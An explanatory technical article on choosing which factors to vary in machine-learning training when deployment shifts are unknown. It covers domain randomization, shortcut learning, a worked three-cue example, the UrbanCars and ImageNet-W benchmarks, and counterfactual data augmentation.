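# Choosing which factors to vary in training when deployment shifts are unknown

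## Factors, ranges and the kinds of shift

Developers of machine-learning systems vary training conditions so that the system will work in conditions it was not trained on. They may vary the lighting and surface friction for a robot, the backgrounds for an image classifier, or the prompt wording and available tools for a language model. They have to choose what to vary before the system is deployed, when they don't yet know how deployment will differ from training.

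For example, developers might train a warehouse robot to lift boxes from a packing table in a simulator, under bright, dim and coloured light, with boxes that range from slippery to rough. They keep the simulated table 75 centimetres high because every table in the first warehouse is that height. At a second site, the robot works as well as before under yellower lamps and with glossier boxes, but the tables are 90 centimetres high. The robot never trained on a different table height, so its arm may well come down as if the surface were 15 centimetres lower than it is.

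A factor is a respect in which situations can differ, such as lighting, friction or table height. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a factor in robotics as a group of changes that a person would recognise as one thing and that affect a task in a common way. Different changes to the lamps, for example, all count as "lighting". The paper then classifies changes by whether they alter the camera image, the instruction, or the behaviour of an expert doing the task. A new surface colour alters only the image, while a new surface height also alters the motion that the task requires.

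That difference separates nuisances from signals. A nuisance is a factor that should not change the right answer or action, while a signal carries information about it that the system should keep using. For the warehouse robot, lamp colour is a nuisance and table height is a signal. Friction is also a signal, although a camera cannot see it, because a slippery box needs a firmer grip. Whether a factor is a nuisance or a signal depends on the task. For example, the colour of a box is a nuisance to a robot that stacks boxes but a signal to one that sorts them by colour. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes an observation as *o*(*x*, *e*), where *x* stands for the relevant properties of the scene and *e* for the irrelevant ones. Training over many values of *e* encourages a model to ignore *e*, provided that the correct label does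 not depend on *e*. Table height does not meet this condition, because the correct action depends on it.

The support of the training distribution is the set of situations it can produce, however rarely. For the warehouse robot, the support includes many lamp colours and degrees of roughness, but only one table height. A deployment shift is a difference between the distribution of situations in training and the distribution in use. Some shifts stay inside the support. If dim light was rare in the simulator but is common at the new site, the distribution has shifted even though no situation is new.

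### Four ways deployment can differ

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers how policies, the rules a trained system uses to pick its actions, perform in new situations without further training. One of its examples makes most of the distinctions exact. In it, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a plot of friction against gravity, training covers two straight lines that meet at a corner.

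In a deployment with friction 0.7 and gravity 1, the friction is within the range varied in training, even if training never drew exactly 0.7. This is the mildest case, which the survey calls interpolation. For the warehouse robot, an example is a shade of yellow between two shades from the simulator.

A friction of 1.1 is outside the range. Real projects also train over limited ranges. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across simulated tables between 0.73 and 0.77 metres high. A table at 0.76 metres is inside that range, and one at 0.90 metres is far outside it.

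When friction and gravity are both 0.5, each value is familiar but the combination is new. How much this matters depends on the factors. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, reports that the robot-control model π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of trials under one change of conditions, 92.5% under another, and 12.5% under both together. If the two changes had caused failures independently, the model would have succeeded in about 65% of trials with both. The changes were imposed at test time, so the result does not measure how well a model combines factors that its own training varied, but it does show that a model can do well under each change alone and poorly under both.

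The remaining case is a change in an unvaried factor, one that training left constant or always tied to the right answer. The table at the second warehouse is an example. An experiment with a real robot arm shows how this differs from a new combination. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) taught the arm to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They collected demonstrations for one policy while changing table height and four other factors, one at a time, and the same number for another policy in a single setup. Both policies also learned from a large older collection of robot demonstrations. Each test then changed two factors at once. In the 36 tests where one of them was table height, the first policy succeeded 19 times and the second 7 times. The first policy's new demonstrations had included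 both changes separately, while the second policy's had included neither.

A factor that never varies in training is the hardest to plan for because the training data contain no information about its effect. Training at several levels of friction shows how the right push changes as friction falls, and the trend may continue a little past the edge of the range. But if the table is always 75 centimetres high, a policy that locates the surface and a policy that lowers the arm to a fixed point fit the data equally well. A policy may also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not reliably in deployment. Ordinary testing does not reveal these problems, since developers usually test on situations held back from the same source, where the table is also 75 centimetres high. Developers can widen a range that turns out too narrow only if they have listed the factor.

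A change in an unvaried factor does not always do harm. Under the benchmark's standard conditions, π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of trials. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that a new texture on the work surface left the success rate at 94.2%, while a change in the height of a receiving or supporting surface cut it to about 36%, averaged over four groups of tasks. Nobody could have told from the standard score which change would hurt. The nuisance–signal divide may explain part of the difference. In their own robot trials, Gao and colleagues found that policies generally withstood purely visual changes, except in camera angle, better than changes that called for new behaviour. They suspect that earlier training on images and text supplies some of the visual robustness.

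### Ways of adding variation

Domain randomization means training in a simulator that draws its parameters at random, usually again for each episode (one attempt at the task). Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe it as widely adopted and distinguish visual randomization, which changes textures and lighting, from dynamics randomization, which changes masses, frictions and forces.

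Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and keeps or adjusts their labels. It needs no simulator, but *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) points out that it can only make changes that are possible after the observation has been recorded. A program can recolour the table in a photograph of a robot arm, but it can't easily work out how the arm should have moved if the table had been higher.

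Developers can also collect real data under varied conditions by recording new demonstrations after raising the table, swapping the fork or moving the robot to another kitchen, but someone has to spend time making each change.

Developers can also generate varied tasks, for example by having a program build new game levels or a language model write many versions of a request. In Procgen, a suite of video games for testing generalization, a random seed determines each level, and developers usually train on 200 levels. Seeds make variety easy to produce, but *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that they do not give control over individual factors, so an experimenter cannot change one thing in a level and keep the rest the same.

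### The decision problem

A developer has to choose which factors to vary, which values each will take and how often each value will appear. The aim is to perform well across deployment situations, but the developer has no sample of them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this as the usual setting for domain randomization, where the target is unknown or hard to use for training. Even a modest sample from the new warehouse would let the developers measure the tables or adjust the model to the new data. Without one, they rely on judgement about how warehouses differ.

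The list of candidate factors may also be incomplete. The taxonomy by Gao and colleagues groups the factors of robot manipulation into 22 "axes", but they say that they derived these from experience and that later work may find more. Checking even a known list takes many trials. They ran more than 1,600 on real robots and covered 14 axes.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is easy to construct problems in which success in new situations is impossible without prior knowledge of those situations. Any choice of factors therefore rests on an assumption about deployment, even if the developer doesn't state it.

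Training cannot vary every factor, because the list of possible factors has no end. The new table could be higher, tilted, springy, wet or highly reflective, and each of these can be divided further. A simulator also has only the parameters its builders gave it. Liu and David list air resistance, noise and sensor delay among the seemingly minor factors that simulators often omit, and randomizing every parameter in a simulator would not vary the factors it omits.

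The next obstacle is the number of combinations, which is *k* to the power *N* for *N* factors with *k* values each. The kitchen experiment had five factors with four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations, and Gao and colleagues collected demonstrations for 16 of them. Covering each value at least once takes a number of changes proportional to *k* times *N*. This is feasible, but it suffices only if the model can combine familiar values in new ways. The kitchen results on this were mixed. When the fork's position and the table's height both changed, even the policy trained on varied data succeeded in only 2 of 9 tests, perhaps because each change alters the grasp and the two together require a grasp that no demonstration contained.

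Simulation makes each extra example easy to produce, but Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, note that the time needed to evaluate a policy across randomized worlds grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They advise starting with a small set of parameters that are likely to matter, based on prior knowledge. Some parameters, such as the mass of an idealized rolling ball, have no effect.

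Variation can also lower performance. Muratore and colleagues warn that learning fails altogether if the random disturbances are too strong. In simulated trials by Gao and colleagues, policies that had to handle five varying factors succeeded less often than policies that had to handle two, even with ten times as many demonstrations. The five-factor tests were also harder, so the gap is not due only to training on more variation, but it shows how quickly the need for data rises.

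Finally, some factors are signals. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, gave every object in their simulator a random texture so that their detector would learn to find objects by shape and size, regardless of colour. That suited their task, but the same training would leave a robot unable to pick out the red box. Varying a signal is often right, provided the labelled action is updated to match. If data augmentation made the table look higher but kept the old arm movement as the label, it would teach the warehouse robot to strike the table.

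### The origin of domain randomization

Muratore and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than its name, to 1995 work by Nick Jakobi and others. Jakobi's group added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors, then transferred the controller to a real robot. In 1997 Jakobi argued that controllers evolved to work reliably amid enough noise would transfer even from an inaccurate simulation. Later methods mostly randomize the simulator's own parameters.

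Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions without using any real photographs. They built simulated hallways and randomized the wall textures, lights and furniture, with no attempt at realism. They reasoned that wider variation in simulation would be more likely to include the properties of the real world. A side experiment supported this reasoning. A network trained on randomized hallways recognised free space in real images better than one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings. In real corridors the drone flew on average 27 metres between collisions in one building and 14 in another.

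Training had included no staircases or reflective glass doors. The drone climbed steadily above a staircase until it reached the experimenters' safety limit on altitude. It crashed at a glass door that reflected the hallway. The random wall textures had included glass, but only as a surface pattern, and no simulated door had shown a reflected hallway.

A few months later, Tobin and colleagues expressed this hope in its best-known form, that with enough variability in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like "just another variation". Their detector, trained only on crude simulated images, located simple shapes in 480 real photographs with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres. A robot using such detectors grasped the target in 38 of 40 attempts. The detector's accuracy depended on what they varied in training. When they left stray objects out of the simulated scenes, the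 average error on real tables with stray objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

Later in 2017, Peng and colleagues extended the approach from appearance to physics by randomizing 95 parameters. Their policy pushed the real puck to its target in 89% of trials. When they repeated the training with the puck's friction fixed, success fell to 48%.

Peng and colleagues varied table height by only four centimetres. Tobin and colleagues kept it constant because they were estimating positions from a single uncalibrated camera, and a known table height reduced the task to two dimensions.

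## What a model learns about a factor that never varies

An unvaried factor may be constant, like the 75-centimetre table in the warehouse simulator, or it may change only in step with the right answer, as colour would if every slippery box were blue. If the factor is constant, something other than the training data determines how the model reacts when that factor later changes. Training pushes the model to use a factor that changes with the right answer, because doing so improves the training score.

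### When the factor is constant

Suppose the warehouse robot has a simple controller that stops the gripper at a height of *v* × *h* + *b*, where *h* is the table height in metres reported by a sensor, and *v* and *b* are numbers adjusted in training. The developers want *v* = 1 and *b* = 0, which puts the gripper at the surface of any table. But *h* is 0.75 in every training episode, so infinitely many pairs fit the data, because any pair that satisfies 0.75 × *v* + *b* = 0.75 does. With *v* = 0 and *b* = 0.75, for example, the controller ignores the sensor and always stops the gripper at 0.75 metres.

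Many pairs of *v* and *b* score perfectly in the simulator, and the starting values decide which pair training finds. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes *v* and *b* in small steps that reduce the error. Because *h* never varies, every step changes them in the same ratio, 0.75 to 1. From *v* = 0 and *b* = 0, training ends at *v* = 0.36 and *b* = 0.48. On the 90-centimetre tables of the second warehouse, this controller sends the gripper to 80.4 centimetres, nearly 10 centimetres below the surface. If the developers start from *v* = 1 and *b* = 0, perhaps because an earlier project trained the controller on many tables, training changes nothing and the gripper stops in the right place at both sites. The unit of measurement also matters. If the sensor reports decimetres, so that *h* is 7.5, training from zero ends near *v* = 0.98, and the error on the taller tables is about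 3 millimetres.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that this is common in deep learning and that developers often treat such models as interchangeable because their test scores match.

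One example is an epidemic model fitted to the early part of an outbreak. Infections then grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. A modeler can estimate the difference between the two terms from early case counts, but not either term alone. β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.4 with *D* = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard model, the first pair leads to a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to about 15%.

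The same thing happens in image models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights and the order of the training data. Their scores were almost the same on ordinary test images but varied more on corrupted ones. Models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina also diverged on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Disagreement between such runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because the runs share an architecture and usually a pretrained starting point, and may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

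Pretraining often matters more than the seed, because it can expose the model to variation in a factor that later training held constant. Gao and colleagues suspected that pretraining explained the visual robustness of their robot policies. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that overlays written class names on photographs, offers a similar explanation for differences between image models. It suggests that CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, attend to written hints, while DINOv2, which learned from images alone, does not.

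### When the factor moves with the right answer

If every slippery box in training is blue, a robot that grips blue boxes harder will do well in training, and a robot that ignores colour may do worse. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures like this one, in which the model that predicts best on the training distribution is the wrong model for deployment. Trying more seeds or collecting more data of the same kind will not fix a structural failure. A related failure in reinforcement learning is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

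The more reliably a shortcut predicts the label in training, the more a model tends to rely on it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied this reliability in altered handwritten digits, then tested on data where the shortcut's link to the label was nearly reversed. Up to a reliability of 85%, methods for suppressing the shortcut gained little over ordinary training. At 98%, the best of them improved AUROC (how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) by 25 to 30 points. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays.

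When several cues all predict the label perfectly, training is again underspecified, because a model can fit the data by using any of them. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, built training sets of this kind for models that find answers in a passage. A model could find the answer in every training example by using any of three cues: the answer was in the first sentence, that sentence was the most similar to the question, and the passage held only one name or quantity of the type the question asked for. The researchers then tested the models on examples where only one of the cues still held. The models did best where the answer was in the first sentence, which suggests that they had learned mainly to look there, though they had also partly learned the other two shortcuts.

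Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, share an architecture but were pretrained differently. RoBERTa performed better when none of the shortcuts worked, which Shinoda and colleagues attribute to its pretraining. They also found that when a shortcut was easier to learn, a smaller share of counterexamples was needed to make accuracy equal with and without it. Rare variation may therefore be enough to counter a shortcut that is easy to learn, but not one that is harder to learn.

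Varying a factor can help even if the factor still predicts the label. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) randomly moved a spurious cue in their training images by up to two pixels on each pass through the data. Test performance improved significantly, although the cue still predicted the label and no other pixels had changed. They argue that the movement made the cue harder to learn, which gave the model time to learn the more useful features, which it picks up more slowly.

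### A worked example with three cues

A small calculation shows what happens when a developer randomizes some shortcuts and misses others. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model sees one core cue, whose relationship to the label will hold in deployment, and two nuisance cues, whose relationship to it may change. In training, each cue equals *y* plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise has variance 1 for the core cue and 0.25 for each nuisance cue, so each nuisance cue predicts the label better than the core cue does.

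The model learns a weight for each cue by least squares and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. In this setting, a cue's weight is its precision (1 divided by its noise variance) divided by 1 plus the sum of all the precisions. The core cue has a precision of 1 and the two nuisance cues each have a precision of 4, so the weights are 0.1 for the core cue and 0.4 for each nuisance cue.

Now the developer randomizes the first nuisance, so that it no longer has any relation to *y*. Its weight falls to zero and it drops out of the sum. The core's weight becomes 1/6 (0.167) and the second nuisance's becomes 4/6 (0.667), so the model relies more on the second nuisance than before. If the developer randomizes both nuisances, their weights are zero and the core's is 0.5.

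Suppose deployment reverses the second nuisance, so that it equals −*y* plus noise. For a case with *y* = +1, the original model's total now averages 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It is above zero, and so correct, about 63% of the time. The model that trained with the first nuisance randomized has an average total of 0.167 − 0.667 = −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37, and it is right only about 9% of the time. The same method gives the accuracy for each kind of deployment:

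| Deployment | Nothing randomized | First nuisance randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as original training data | 99.9% | 98.7% | 84% |
| First nuisance reversed | 63% | 98.7% | 84% |
| Second nuisance reversed | 63% | 9% | 84% |
| Both reversed | 1% | 9% | 84% |

Randomizing only some of the nuisance factors can therefore do harm. In the original model, the intact first nuisance offset the reversed second one, so the core cue decided the prediction. Randomizing the first nuisance removed that offset. Whether randomizing only some factors helps or hurts depends on which nuisance changes in deployment, which the developer does not know in advance.

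Randomizing both nuisances makes accuracy the same in every row, but lowers it in familiar conditions from a possible 99.9% to 84%. Accuracy falls there because the nuisances carried real information about the label and the core cue is noisy. If the only possible change is a reversal of the second nuisance, randomizing both gives better average accuracy than randomizing neither only when the chance of that reversal is above about 43%. If the two nuisances can only reverse together, the threshold is about 16%.

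Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general rule for linear classifiers with any number of shortcuts. In that model, every cue either agrees or disagrees with the label, and a cue's strength grows with its reliability in training. The classifier is right when the combined strength of the core and the unrandomized shortcuts that point the right way exceeds that of the unrandomized shortcuts that point the wrong way. In the example above, the precisions correspond to these strengths. With the second nuisance reversed, the balance is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, so the original model is right more often than not. Randomizing the first nuisance removes 4 and leaves −3, so the model is then wrong more often than not.

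By the rule, randomizing one more shortcut can lower accuracy in a particular case but never in the worst case. In the table, the worst figure rises from 1% to 9% to 84% across the columns. The list of shortcuts to randomize doesn't always have to be complete. It only has to be long enough that the core outweighs all the shortcuts that remain. One randomization isn't enough in the example, because the core has strength 1 and the remaining nuisance has strength 4. If the core's noise variance were 0.2, its strength would be 5, and randomizing either nuisance alone would keep accuracy above half in every row.

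Alavi assumes that the developer randomizes the chosen shortcuts in every training example. In simulations that altered only half the examples, models still placed some weight on those shortcuts, and only 35% of the predicted losses in accuracy occurred. Mixing altered and unaltered data therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit of randomizing.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset that closely resembles the three-cue example. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the added object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Within each car type, the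 two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5% and neither matches in 0.25%.

A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached 97.6% accuracy on test images with the same mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues call these drops the background gap, the co-occurring-object gap and the combined gap.

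They then tried group-robust training, which divides the training images into groups and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It needs a label for each shortcut to form the groups. When the researchers supplied only background labels, the background gap shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above because the researchers used the same partial labels to select the ordinary classifier.) With only object labels, the object gap nearly vanished, but the background gap grew from 15.4 to 31.4. The combined gap shrank in both experiments, as Alavi's rule predicts for the worst case.

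With labels for both shortcuts, the same method reduced all three gaps, but accuracy on the familiar mix fell to 91.6%. A different method that used both sets of labels almost eliminated the gaps and lowered accuracy on the familiar mix to 89.0%. The loss of accuracy is smaller than in the worked example, presumably because a car's shape predicts its type better than the noisy core cue predicted its label.

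Alavi repeated the test in 2026 with photographs of birds that had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with no randomization to 93.4% or 85.8% with one factor randomized, and to 98.2% with both. Accuracy changed in the same directions in a version of CLIP, whether Alavi retrained the whole model or only a final layer. The drops from randomizing one factor were far smaller than the collapse in the three-cue example. Birds are easy for a pretrained network to recognise, so the core cue is strong.

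Randomization again lowers accuracy in familiar conditions when the core features are weak. In another of Alavi's tests, a network without pretraining had to tell cats from dogs in small images that contained four artificial shortcuts. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy in familiar conditions and 0% in the worst group. Randomizing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Randomizing only some shortcuts did not protect the network against the others.

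Errors in the altered images can undo the benefit of randomizing a factor. In 5% of the altered bird images, Alavi showed a bird of the wrong class but kept the old label. When Alavi randomized only the background, these errors reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, because they made the bird seem an unreliable guide to the label and the watermark a dependable one by comparison. The network was more robust to such errors when both the background and the watermark were randomized.

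Adding a second shortcut can also reduce a model's reliance on the first. *MiMu* (2025) trained transformers on images with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. It reports that the networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and that adding watermarks reduced their reliance on backgrounds. Similarly, in the three-cue example, a nuisance has a weight of 0.667 when it is the only one available and 0.4 when another is available too.

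#### A watermark that nobody had listed

The shortcuts in UrbanCars are artificial, but Li and colleagues also found a natural one in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for image classification. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has this watermark, so ordinary testing could go on for years without exposing the shortcut.

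The researchers overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average. Versions of CLIP trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images lost 3.6 to 4.9 points, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. Some carton pictures in their training data also have watermarks.

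Here again, attempts to fix one shortcut often strengthened another. Randomly restyling the training images, which is meant to stop a classifier from relying on texture, increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. Replacing backgrounds also increased it. The researchers suggest that these changes leave the watermark in place or even make it stand out.

The paper's remedy is a last-layer ensemble. A shared network extracts features from the image, and several final layers each learn to classify it. One final layer trains on unaltered images, and each of the others trains on a single kind of alteration, such as new backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with a familiar accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet-W, it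 reduced the drop in accuracy from 25.4 to 6.2 points. Using separate layers thus avoids much of the performance loss that comes from making a single model ignore every nuisance. But the developer has to know the number and types of shortcuts to write an alteration for each, so the method could not have addressed the watermark before someone noticed it.

Making models larger has not removed the problem. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work on language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and found that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts and in some studies were more prone. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models on UrbanCars without further training and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

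### Editing text to flip the label

The developer in the three-cue example had to name each nuisance to randomize it. Counterfactually augmented data seem to avoid this requirement. People change a training example as little as possible to make a different label correct, and the model trains on both versions. Everything they left unchanged now appears with both labels, so it cannot predict either.

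In the three-cue example, suppose an editor copies every case, reverses the core cue and the label in each copy, and leaves the nuisances unchanged. Each nuisance then agrees with the label in only half the combined data. The weights become 0.5, 0 and 0, the same as if the developer had randomized both nuisances, but nobody had to list the nuisances.

The method's weakness is that it treats every unedited feature this way, including useful ones. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that a lady's two children are eating a pizza. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, which turns a correct inference into a contradiction. A model trained on many such pairs learns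 to check the verb. It may then miss a contradiction in which "two" has become "three", because the number was the same in both versions of each training pair.

By the arithmetic above, if the first "nuisance" were a stable signal, the best model would use it together with the core and reach 98.7% accuracy on the original distribution, even without the second nuisance. A model trained with edits to the core alone ignores the first nuisance and reaches 84%. Joshi and He derive a related condition in their own linear model, with all the signals scaled to a total squared strength of 1. Editing only some signals gives a higher error than editing none if the edited signals account for less than about 0.77 of that total.

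They tested the idea on sentence pairs by sorting crowdworkers' edits into types, such as inserting words or changing a quantity. Each model trained on 1,400 examples, either all ordinary ones or 700 ordinary ones plus their edited versions. The model whose edited examples were all insertions reached 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, against 74.9% for the model trained only on ordinary examples. It did worse than the ordinary model on edits that changed a negation (55.0% against 69.3%) or a quantity (66.3% against 74.4%). On a set of yes-or-no questions, though, training on word replacements also helped with quantity changes and insertions.

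Diversity of edits mattered more than their number. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy on sentences from other sources rose. When they added more edited data from the same collection, its advantage over ordinary data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples. The edited data also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on other sources from 73.8% to 70.0%, while BERT, which had less pretraining, gained slightly. They suggest this is probably because a better pretrained model can already pick up many useful features from ordinary examples, so its accuracy suffers more when the edits make those features look irrelevant.

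The edits also strengthened the shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Negation words were already more common in contradictions, and the edits increased this imbalance. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on test sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

Huang, Liu and Bowman had already found, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), that edited examples gave no advantage over a similar number of new unedited examples. Looser edits may do better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, and classifiers trained on these rewrites beat those trained on crowdworkers' minimal edits in most tests on reviews from other sources. This fits Joshi and He's account, since a free rewrite changes several signals at once.

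### Why unknown shortcuts need an assumption

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot work out from training data which cues are shortcuts without further information or assumptions. Their counterexample has a label and two yes-or-no cues, A and B. In the training data, A matches the label 75% of the time and B 85% of the time.

These data could have come from a process in which A is the stable cue, right 75% of the time everywhere, and B is a shortcut, right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The data mix the two environments equally. They could also have come from a process in which B is stable at 85% and A is the shortcut, right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both processes give exactly the same probability for every combination of A, B and the label, so an algorithm given only the mixed data cannot distinguish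 them. Yet a model that suits one process will fail when the shortcut changes in the other. Lin and colleagues show that any such mixed dataset has an alternative explanation of this kind.

Both cases used coloured handwritten digits. On test data where the shortcut was usually wrong, ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was the stable cue and colour the shortcut, and 80.1% when the roles were swapped. EIIL, a method designed to infer the shortcut, scored 67.2% in the first case, where its built-in assumption was true, and 17.8% in the second, where it was false. Methods that were also given the environment each example came from did well in both cases.

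EIIL and a similar method, JTT, train a first model briefly and use its errors to infer the shortcut. The UrbanCars results show that this is fragile when there are two shortcuts, in this case the background and an object. After one pass through the data, the first model had learned mainly the background, and JTT reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the first model relied more on the object, and JTT reduced the object gap to 5.3 points but raised the background gap to 23.3. A developer can't tell from the training data whether one pass or two is the right choice.

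More recent methods bring in outside knowledge through other models. Alavi tested a procedure in which a vision-language model describes the images that a classifier gets wrong and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate shortcuts. The procedure then alters each candidate to see whether the classifier's output changes. On UrbanCars it found both shortcuts and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, but it could choose its alterations from a library made for the benchmarks. When an image generator made the alterations instead, worst-group accuracy reached 72.0%. The image-generator version did no better than ordinary training on a set of celebrity portraits, where hair colour was the label and gender was the shortcut.

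## Listing the candidates and separating nuisances from signals

Training data alone cannot show which cues will fail in deployment, so developers have to use outside knowledge to list the factors that might change. For each factor, they then have to decide whether training can randomize it or must preserve its link to the right answer.

### Where lists of factors come from

For a robot trained in simulation, the quickest list of candidates is the simulator's settings. According to Muratore and colleagues, developers typically vary the shape and inertia of bodies, friction and contact, motor delays and efficiency, sensor noise, and visual settings such as colour, lighting, camera position and glare. This list omits anything the simulator does not model, and the settings it includes may still be wrong. For example, friction is hard to model and simulators often underestimate it, so a policy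 may learn motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving.

Experts can fill some of the gaps. Muratore and colleagues report that most papers on walking robots emphasize terrain and contact, that drone developers add gusts of wind, and that many teams add random delay and noise to the motors. Experts tend to overlook things that have never varied in their own work, such as the height of the tables in the first warehouse.

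Past failures add factors that nobody had thought of. The drone that crashed at a glass door added reflections to the list, and the carton pictures in ImageNet added watermarks. But a record of failures covers only conditions that some system has already met, and an engineer may record the wrong cause, such as "glass" instead of the reflected hallway for the drone's crash.

Developers can also start from a written description of the intended operating conditions, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. In automated driving this is called an operational design domain. Developers can also use it to decide what to leave out. Training does not have to cover snow, for example, if the vehicle will never drive itself in snow and can recognise snow and stop safely. But the entries are often broad. "Rain" includes glare from wet roads, spray from lorries and drops on the lens, and each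 may affect the system differently. A description of roads and weather can also miss changes in the vehicle itself, such as a camera refitted at a slightly different angle.

### A checklist of six sources of shift

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for reinforcement learning, sort shifts by where they enter the loop between a policy and its surroundings. Their six sources can serve as a checklist, applied here to the warehouse robot:

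| Source | What changes | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the world responds to the same action | Heavier boxes, or gripper pads worn smooth |
| Observation | The information that reaches the policy | Dust on the lens, or a height sensor that reads 2 centimetres too high |
| Action | What the motors do with a command | A worn motor that delivers less force than the command specifies |
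| Reward or cost | The feedback used for learning or for judging safety | A faulty sensor that records dropped boxes as delivered |
| Latency | The timing of sensing and acting | Camera images that arrive a tenth of a second late |
| Semantics | The scene or the structure of the task | Taller tables, new lamps or a different drop-off point |

The warehouse robot's developers varied lighting, which belongs under semantics, and friction, which belongs under dynamics. The checklist would also prompt them to consider latency and worn motors. The reward row matters mainly if the robot keeps learning after deployment or if someone uses the reward to monitor it, because a finished policy does not normally use the reward to choose its actions.

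The developers have to identify the factors in each checklist category themselves. Table height, for example, belongs under semantics, but they will find it only if they ask which objects could be somewhere else. They also have to say how much each factor might change and whether it could vary during an episode.

How much each source matters depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest algorithms on a simulated hopping robot and a simulated arm that pushes an object. Changes in dynamics hurt performance most in both. For the hopping robot, latency was second and lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction leads to a fall. For the arm, moving the goal was second and lowered the score by about a quarter.

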